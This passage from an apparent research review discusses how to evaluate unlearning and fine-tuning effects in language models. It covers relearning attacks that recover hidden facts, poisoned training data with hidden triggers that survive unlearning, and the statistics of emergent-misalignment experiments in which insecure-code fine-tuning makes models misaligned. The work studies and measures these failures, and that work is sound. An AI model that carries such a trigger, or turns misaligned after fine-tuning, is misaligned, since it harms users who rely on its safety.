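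Deeb and Roger avoided part of the problem through their choice of facts. They retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others that nobody could work out from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of every method they tried that left the model's other abilities mostly intact, which is good evidence that those methods had hidden the facts.

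The 88% is relative to the original model's accuracy, though, and even a model that knew nothing would score well above zero. The questions had four options, so guessing gets 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, guessing would count as 25/70, or 36%, recovery. Deeb and Roger checked this minimum on one dataset, of random names and birth years, by retraining a model that had never learned them. Its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. For two of the three unlearning methods, recovery on this dataset was below 35%, so those methods may have removed the information. The models had learned these facts in fine-tuning, which suggests that tests on recently taught facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is for pretraining data.

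Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case for relearning tests in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean text for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the reference did.

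As a control for the imitation training, Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the reference, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The bilingual model had the same imitation training as this control, so the difference between them must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. The reference might have learned more slowly because it had seen only half as much text, but a second experiment makes this unlikely. In that experiment, the researchers replaced multiplication and division problems with extra English text instead of deleting them, and the result was similar.

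They used this finding to design a better method. It first suppresses the unwanted ability, then partly scrambles the weights with noise, and finally trains the scrambled model to imitate the suppressed one. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a retrained model, but producing it took 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining. Removing information thoroughly may not take much less computation than retraining.

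Other ways of scoring relearning can mislead. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains the unlearned model again on 40 of 400 forgotten examples and scores recovery from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full return to the model before unlearning). The scale helps rank methods, but a score of 0.3 does not show how much a model that had never seen the data would have gained from the same 40 examples. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a model retrained without the forgotten data in its test. Its new method resisted relearning better than older methods did, but not as well as the retrained model.

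Gains are also hard to compare when the models start from different accuracies. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly the same accuracy before relearning. A model may also relearn slowly because its general abilities are damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the targeted knowledge recovered by 27 and 30 percentage points after two methods that mainly changed that knowledge, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little. Without a check on general ability, the collapsed models would look the most secure.

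Further training can restore forgotten material even when the training data doesn't include it. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found in *SPQR* that fine-tuning image generators on harmless pictures brought back content that developers had suppressed. Harmless data can similarly weaken a chat model's refusals.

### Unlearning poisoned data

Poisoned data are a hard test of unlearning because the harm isn't a set of facts that a model could stop repeating. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned the training data of image classifiers and of GPT-2, an early language model. They then tested eight unlearning methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. None removed the effects of every kind of poison.

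In one experiment, 2.5% of the pictures carried small changes designed to lower a classifier's accuracy in general. After ten passes of unlearning, the accuracy on clean test pictures was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.6% |
| More training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| More training on the clean data, last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers trained again from scratch | 43.3% |
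| Training reversed on the poisoned data | 10% (guessing) |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Training the poisoned model further on clean data raised its score by 17 points, leaving it 2.5 points below the retrained model. This method did better than the others here on both comparisons, but it typically failed against poison that targets particular pictures, even when overall accuracy was close to that of retraining. Researchers therefore have to test both the retrained model and the one trained further for the attack's intended effect, as well as for overall accuracy.

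Pawelczyk and colleagues also invented a poison for which they know the reference's result without training it. They add random noise ξ to some training pictures and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they calculate for each picture

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where g is the direction in which changing the original picture would most increase the model's error, and ε is the size of the noise. If the model never saw the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and I averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. A higher average means that the noise has left a trace. On the image classifier, most methods passed a standard test of whether an example had been in the training data, but this one found traces after all of them. It works only when the researchers have planted the noise themselves, so it can test a method but can't certify a model that somebody else has poisoned.

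They suggest that poison moves a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean data hardly affect. Further training on clean data would then leave much of the change in place. Experiments on simpler models support both ideas. A later paper, *MUBox* (2025), reports that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the poisoning, and that one method could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of poisoned pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

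All these experiments assume that somebody has found all the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers the more realistic case in which the defender has found only some of it. A model retrained without the known poison still learns the hidden trigger from the rest. By the formal definition, this model is the correct result of unlearning the known examples, yet it is still poisoned. To judge whether the attack is gone, the defender needs a reference model trained without any of the poison. A defender who has missed some of the poisoned examples can't train that model, although researchers who planted them can.

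## Random variation and the number of training runs

The untouched model is one fixed set of weights, so with enough answers researchers can measure its rate on a given test almost exactly. A matched benign control is only one of many models that the same data and settings could have produced, and another seed would have given a somewhat different rate. The same is true of the harmful-data model and of the retrained reference in unlearning. In the median model family in Yang and Yeung's experiment, the loss on about a tenth of the facts differed by 0.93 nats or more between retrainings. A total change therefore includes random variation from training the harmful-data model, while a content effect also includes variation from training the control.

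### How many runs a comparison needs

Let s be the standard deviation of the rate between training runs, and suppose that researchers train k independent harmful-data models. The average of their rates has variance s²/k. The untouched model adds nothing to this, so the estimated total change also has variance s²/k. If there are k controls as well, and their rates vary just as much, the estimated content effect has variance

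s²/k + s²/k = 2s²/k.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Under a normal approximation, the true difference must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For s = 3 percentage points and a true difference of 5 points, the number of runs is

2.8² × 9/25 = 2.8 against the untouched model, and 2.8² × 18/25 = 5.6 per arm against a control.

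Rounded up, that is 3 runs for a comparison with the untouched model and 6 per arm, or 12 in all, for a comparison with a control. Measuring a content effect therefore takes four times as much training as measuring a total change of the same size. Smaller effects need many more runs. A difference of 2.5 points would need 12 runs against the untouched model and 23 per arm against a control.

The approximation treats s as known, but a t-test has to estimate it from the same few runs. This raises the numbers to about 5 runs for a comparison with the untouched model and 7 per arm for a comparison with controls. With only 3 runs against the untouched model, a t-test would detect the five-point difference about 37% of the time. Rank-based tests have a stricter limit. Six ranks can be divided between three harmful-data models and three controls in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided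 p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, however large the effect.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating the variation from a pilot of about ten seeds, then planning enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that small pilots tend to underestimate the variation. In one of their examples, the true standard deviation is 1 but the pilot estimates it as 0.6, which would lead researchers to choose 7 runs when they needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, but few teams could afford that many for a large language model.

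Too few runs can produce both false positives and false negatives. Colas and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learning algorithm with itself, using five seeds for each group, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds failed to show that a new method beat its rivals, but a test with fifteen seeds showed it clearly. A simulation suggested that the five-seed test would have detected a 1.5-fold difference only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for fifteen. So when a study with a few controls reports "no significant content effect", there may still be an effect too small to detect with that many runs.

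The factor of two assumes that the controls vary as much as the harmful-data models. In emergent misalignment experiments, controls usually misbehave so rarely that they vary little, so the variance of the difference is close to s²/k and a few controls are enough. In refusal tests, models trained on harmless data can also vary widely. Cao and colleagues' three Alpaca runs differed by up to 25 points. A team with a fixed budget should train more copies of whichever model varies more.

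### When shared seeds help

Some teams give each harmful-data model and its control the same seed, in the hope that the luck will cancel. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition for this to work. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' rates across seeds, and both vary equally, the variance of the content effect becomes

2s²(1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, the variance is back to s²/k, and the example needs about 3 runs per arm instead of 6. With ρ = 0 there is no gain, and a negative correlation makes the estimate less precise.

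Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy, where the seed fixes the starting conditions and the random events that both policies face. A seed controls less in fine-tuning, and training magnifies tiny differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced about as much variation between runs as any other source of randomness. After the first update, a model trained on harmful answers already differs from one trained on harmless answers by far more than that, so a shared seed may cancel very little of the random variation.

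*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends reusing seeds across the models being compared, which takes no extra compute. This is most likely to help when the seed also determines how examples are split between training and test sets. Reusing seeds does not require a paired analysis. A paired t-test on six pairs requires a t-value of 2.57 for significance, compared with 2.23 for an unpaired test on the same twelve models, so the paired test loses a little power if the correlation between paired results is near zero.

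### What repeated runs have found

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on Dolly and Alpaca, with five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled rose well above its starting level in every combination, so the seed affected the size of the total change but not its direction. The widest spread, the 73% to 82% described earlier, was for a Llama model after four passes through Dolly.

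Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a nine-point range suggests that s is about 4 points. With that much variation, detecting the five-point difference would take about 5 runs against the untouched model, or 10 per arm against a control. These run counts are probably too high for their other settings, since they are based on the widest range.

Some of the range arises because these models generated their answers partly at random. With 440 prompts, this randomness has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so most of the spread probably comes from training. Fraser and colleagues tested individual models five times each and found enough variation to affect a researcher's conclusions. One fine-tuned Llama refused a request for racist insults in one test and fulfilled it in another. Averaging repeated tests reduces this part of the noise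 and takes little compute, but reducing the rest requires more training runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide a direct look at how much a content effect varies. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds for all but one of them, and had a judge score the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The figures below are the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means that insecure code did damage:

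| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

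A team that used only the first seed would have found emergent misalignment in two of these models, while a team that used only the second would have found it in five. The second team would also have reported that insecure code made Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct significantly safer.

These p-values treat each model's 720 answers as the sample, so they test whether two particular trained models differ, not whether insecure code would have the same effect in another training run. Across the 11 models with both seeds, the disagreement between seeds implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for a content effect measured with one seed. A single result below about one point is therefore hard to tell from noise, though the amount of noise surely varies between models.

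Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent only when it is significant in both seeds, which is true of 2 of the 12 models. This rule reduces false positives but misses some real effects. If a real effect had an 80% chance of being significant in each seed, it would be significant in both only 64% of the time. The three models with one significant seed may well have a real but smaller effect, especially since each model's two estimates are both positive.

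### Why resampling the questions is not enough

Researchers with a single training run often calculate an interval by bootstrapping. They draw test questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. They repeat this hundreds of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which shows how much the rate might change with other questions of the same kind. Because all the resampled rates come from one trained model, the interval doesn't measure variation between training runs. This limitation applies to the intervals in EMERGE, which has one seed per setting. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about its own test, noting that 200 questions are not equivalent to 200 training seeds.

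*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a misleading result from a single seed. The error of a fine-tuned model seemed to fall steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as its training set grew, and for one of the steps, the interval from resampling test items excluded zero. When the researchers retrained the model at all four sizes with three new seeds, the average error stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407, so the apparent improvement was due to chance.

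The measured effect of a training method can even change sign from one seed to another. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on its own most common answers. The method raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. The first seed had originally been tested on more problems, but the disagreement remained when all three were scored on the same 175 problems.

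In the LoRA experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. In other studies, the choice of questions can add more uncertainty than the training run. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), three models trained on insecure code with different seeds had misalignment rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75%. The interval for the first model ran from 0.25% to 11.75%, which is much wider than the gap between seeds. More training runs would have made that study's estimates only slightly more precise unless it also used more questions.

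### The same answers scored again

Neither more runs nor more questions will correct a judge that scores too harshly or too leniently. The range of 3.7% to 12.9% that Gupta and colleagues got by rescoring one fixed set of answers came from the model trained on unpopular tastes. They rescored other models' answers too, with scores of exactly 30, the usual cut-off, either left out or counted as misaligned:

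| Training data | Judge | Scores of 30 left out | Scores of 30 counted | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% | |
| Scatological text | GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| Scatological text | GPT-5 mini | 5.2% | 7.2% | |
| Legal dataset from another study | GPT-4o mini | 26.9% | 42.0% | 32.7% |

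The cut-off matters so much because judges tend to give round numbers. GPT-4o mini scored 15% of the coherent answers from the model trained on legal data at exactly 30. The weighted score is the average of all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. It almost never lands exactly on 30, so both rules give the same rate. Using the weighted score doesn't remove the difference between judges.

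Using the same judge for every model helps, but subtracting one model's result from another's doesn't always cancel the judge's bias. A lenient scoring rule raises the result more for a model with many borderline answers than for one with few. The legal and unpopular-tastes models illustrate this, though they are not a matched pair. With GPT-4o mini, the gap between them is 23 points if scores of 30 are left out and 32 points if they count.

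The direction of a large effect is less sensitive to the scoring cut-off. When Bakman and colleagues varied their cut-off between 50 and 90, the misalignment rates changed, but the overall pattern of change from before to after fine-tuning stayed the same across models and tasks. Researchers should check a content effect of a few points under more than one scoring rule before relying on it.

### What a score of zero allows one to claim

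Many benign controls give no misaligned answers, and bootstrapping then can't measure the uncertainty in their misalignment rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* lists a benign fine-tune with 0 misaligned answers out of 700 and an interval from 0 to 0. Resampling 700 zeros can only produce zeros, but the model's true rate could still be above zero.

If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no bad answers in n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for side effects in small trials,

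p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect. For a control with no bad answers, the 95% upper limits are:

| Answers without a bad one | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
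| 400 | 0.75% |
| 700 | 0.43% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the harmful-data model scores 20%, researchers can treat a control with 0 bad answers out of 400 as scoring zero, because the uncertainty is less than one percentage point. The same control is much less useful if the harmful-data model scores 1%, because the difference between four bad answers and none out of 400 is not significant (p = 0.12).

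The rule depends on which observations count as independent. Four hundred answers to eight questions provide little evidence about a ninth. Yang and Yeung were open about a similar problem. Across 45 combinations of model and seed, one of their selection procedures never picked a method that merely suppressed the facts it was meant to erase. The upper limit on the procedure's failure rate is 6.4% if all 45 combinations are independent, but 28.3% if only the nine different models count as independent.

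For claims about training, each run is one independent observation. Suppose a team trains five controls and none becomes misaligned. The rule of three is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45, so up to 45% of such runs could still go wrong. The team would need 59 clean runs to bring that limit below 5%. Five clean controls are good evidence that this training does not usually cause misalignment, but they can't rule out an occasional bad run. Such a run is one possible explanation for the Ministral model that went wrong on secure code.
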